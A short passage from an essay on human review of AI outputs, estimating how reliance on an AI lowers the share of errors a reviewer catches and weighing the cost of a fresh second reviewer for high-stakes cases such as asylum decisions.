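The figure of 34 remaining errors may be much too pessimistic. In most experiments, people trust an AI less after they see it make a mistake, and no experiment has shown that relying on an AI's answer makes people judge the evidence against it more leniently. If reliance only reduced the share of errors a reviewer catches from 80% to 70%, and she reported 95% of those she caught, she would leave about 17 errors, seven more than the fresh reviewer.

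A second reviewer is worth paying for if those seven errors would do enough harm. If a fresh review of all 1,000 outputs costs an extra $2,000, the company pays about $300 for each additional error it removes. With the original figures, it would remove 24 additional errors at about $83 each. Either price would be worth paying to prevent a wrong asylum decision, but not to fix a misplaced comma. A company that doesn't know how much reliance affects its reviewers could therefore still decide to use fresh ones where errors are most harmful.

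The reassuring evidence also comes mainly from errors that people could not reasonably dispute. Experimenters told participants which answers were wrong, and OpenAI's mathematicians were looking at a sign error. Reviewers of asylum decisions and research conclusions rarely get such clear evidence of an error, and much of the harm that oversight should prevent comes from decisions like these.
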